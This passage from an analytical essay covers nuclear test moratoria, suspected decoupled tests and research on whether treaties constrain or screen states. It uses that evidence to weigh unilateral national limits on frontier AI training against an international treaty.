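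American officials then argued that their rivals were already cheating. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, accused China of a secret underground nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to Sama News' *ترامب يدرس استئناف التجارب النووية الأمريكية*, which draws on the New York Times, he said China had used decoupling, which isolates an explosion so that it shakes the ground less. China denies the accusation. DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw cited data from Kazakhstan that he thought very unlikely to show anything but an explosion, according to an AFP report published in Slovenia as *ZDA načrtujejo obnovitev jedrskih poskusov* (2026). But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no convincing evidence of a test. The head of the test-ban treaty's monitoring organisation said it had detected nothing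 consistent with one, and Sama News reported disagreement within the American intelligence agencies.

In March DiNanno told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out underground explosions. He said secret Russian and Chinese tests created an "intolerable disadvantage to the United States not testing", but both countries deny such tests, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). On 30 September, 34 years into the moratorium, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) said the purpose was to improve detection of small nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explained that the experiment imitated a decoupled test so that the United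 States could better detect the kind of testing it suspects in China.

Even if China did not conduct a nuclear test in 2020, the belief that it did has weakened the case for restraint in Washington, because a government acts on how likely it thinks its rival is to show restraint. Better detection could make that restraint seem more likely again. Governments have nothing for AI training like the seismic network that detects nuclear tests, so a suspicion of secret training runs would be harder to disprove.

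DiNanno also said that nobody had discussed tests in the atmosphere. The United States is a party to the 1963 treaty, which France did not join, that bans such tests. The current dispute is about smaller underground tests, which no treaty in force for the United States forbids.

### Do treaties change what states do?

Both American records suggest that governments keep the restraints that burden them least. The same may be true of treaties. By the 1990s several scholars had found that states usually keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They attributed most breaches to unclear wording, weak administrations or changed circumstances. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that this record could be misleading because states choose which treaties to make.

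Downs and colleagues compared the problem to judging school orchestras. A school-board member counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts and finds equally few in both, although one district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra with less practice may have chosen easier music. To compare treaties fairly, they proposed looking at "depth of cooperation", or how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

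Their model of a tariff agreement shows why depth matters. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by abandoning the agreement for a time. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement, so deeper cuts need longer punishments. With the numbers they chose, two periods of punishment can sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. An AI treaty that only required companies to publish safety frameworks would be shallow by this measure, and might work with little enforcement. The MIRI draft's ban on large training runs would be very deep.

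The best-known statistical dispute about treaty effects concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) founding treaty, which forbids members that accept it to restrict payments for imports, interest and other current transactions. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent, and the IMF rarely punishes a breach. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that markets punish breaches instead, because a government that breaks a legal promise loses credibility with investors. She estimated that acceptance made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

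von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII had restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, and the others in 76 per cent. But much of the change came before the legal commitment. Among countries that later accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the last four years beforehand. The IMF generally urged countries to accept once they had already removed their restrictions.

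A comparison of members and non-members therefore resembles a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Von Stein used a statistical model that tries to allow for unmeasured differences between the groups, such as a government's commitment to open markets. In this model, Article VIII made a country 13 percentage points less likely to reimpose restrictions in the first year after lifting them, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that the treaty mainly screened countries, because the effort needed to join kept out those unlikely to comply. Investors could therefore tell from membership which governments were serious.

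In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, published alongside von Stein's article, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. They also found technical faults in her model. When they removed its correction for selection but kept her other choices, the estimated first-year effect rose only from about 10 to 14 points, so selection could not explain most of the gap between the two studies. Much of the gap came from how each study accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions.

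Simmons and Hopkins then paired countries that accepted Article VIII with countries that did not but had similar past restrictions. They checked that the two groups were alike in wealth, trade, membership of the world trade system and other measures. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66 countries that had accepted. In the year after acceptance, these countries were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their matches, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 4 to 43 points. Matching also can't rule out differences that nobody measured.

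The reply makes it likely that Article VIII changed conduct at least for a while, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Article VIII may also be a poor guide to AI. The IMF publishes data on each country's restrictions, so investors can see when a government breaks its promise, but a government that trained a model in secret would not damage its reputation until someone found out.

The dispute matters to a state that wants credit for its own AI laws. If treaties mostly screen for states that would comply anyway, a non-party with strict laws may be just as reliable as a member, but it has given up an easy way to prove it and needs another credible signal, such as admitting foreign inspectors. If treaties also constrain their members, a member is more likely to keep its rules when they become inconvenient than a non-party with identical rules.

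### The case for acting alone

National action is often much faster than a treaty. Congress stopped American nuclear tests four years before governments finished the test-ban treaty, which is still not in force thirty years later. The AIM Act committed the United States to cutting HFCs before it joined the Kigali Amendment. A government that waits for an AI treaty may leave several generations of frontier models unregulated.

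Acting first can also set an example. In the original two-state case, once one state visibly and firmly restrains itself, its rival gets 4 by doing the same and 3 by racing, so it does best to follow. If racing alone yields 5 instead, the rival does better to race.

Other states have matched some unilateral pauses in nuclear testing but not others. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, but Ronald Reagan's administration continued its own, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991. France suspended its tests in April 1992 and the United States followed that October, though China went on testing until 1996. The cold war had ended by 1992, and the French and American governments had less to fear from stopping. Whether China matched an American pause on frontier AI training would similarly depend on what the Chinese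 government thought it could gain by continuing.

Treaties can also fail. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Mine Ban Treaty because they fear Russia. Ukraine, which is at war, said it was suspending its obligations, and the other parties replied that the treaty does not allow this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The United States withdrew from treaties on medium-range missiles and observation flights, citing Russian violations. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

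But leaving a treaty usually takes time. The Mine Ban Treaty requires six months' notice, and a country at war when that period ends must remain a party until the war is over. Other governments had six months to prepare for Finland's departure, but no warning of Hegseth's memo.

A state outside an AI treaty could give its rivals some of the protection a treaty provides by making a binding public declaration, as France did on atmospheric nuclear tests. It could promise to cap training runs and to give twelve months' notice before lifting the cap.
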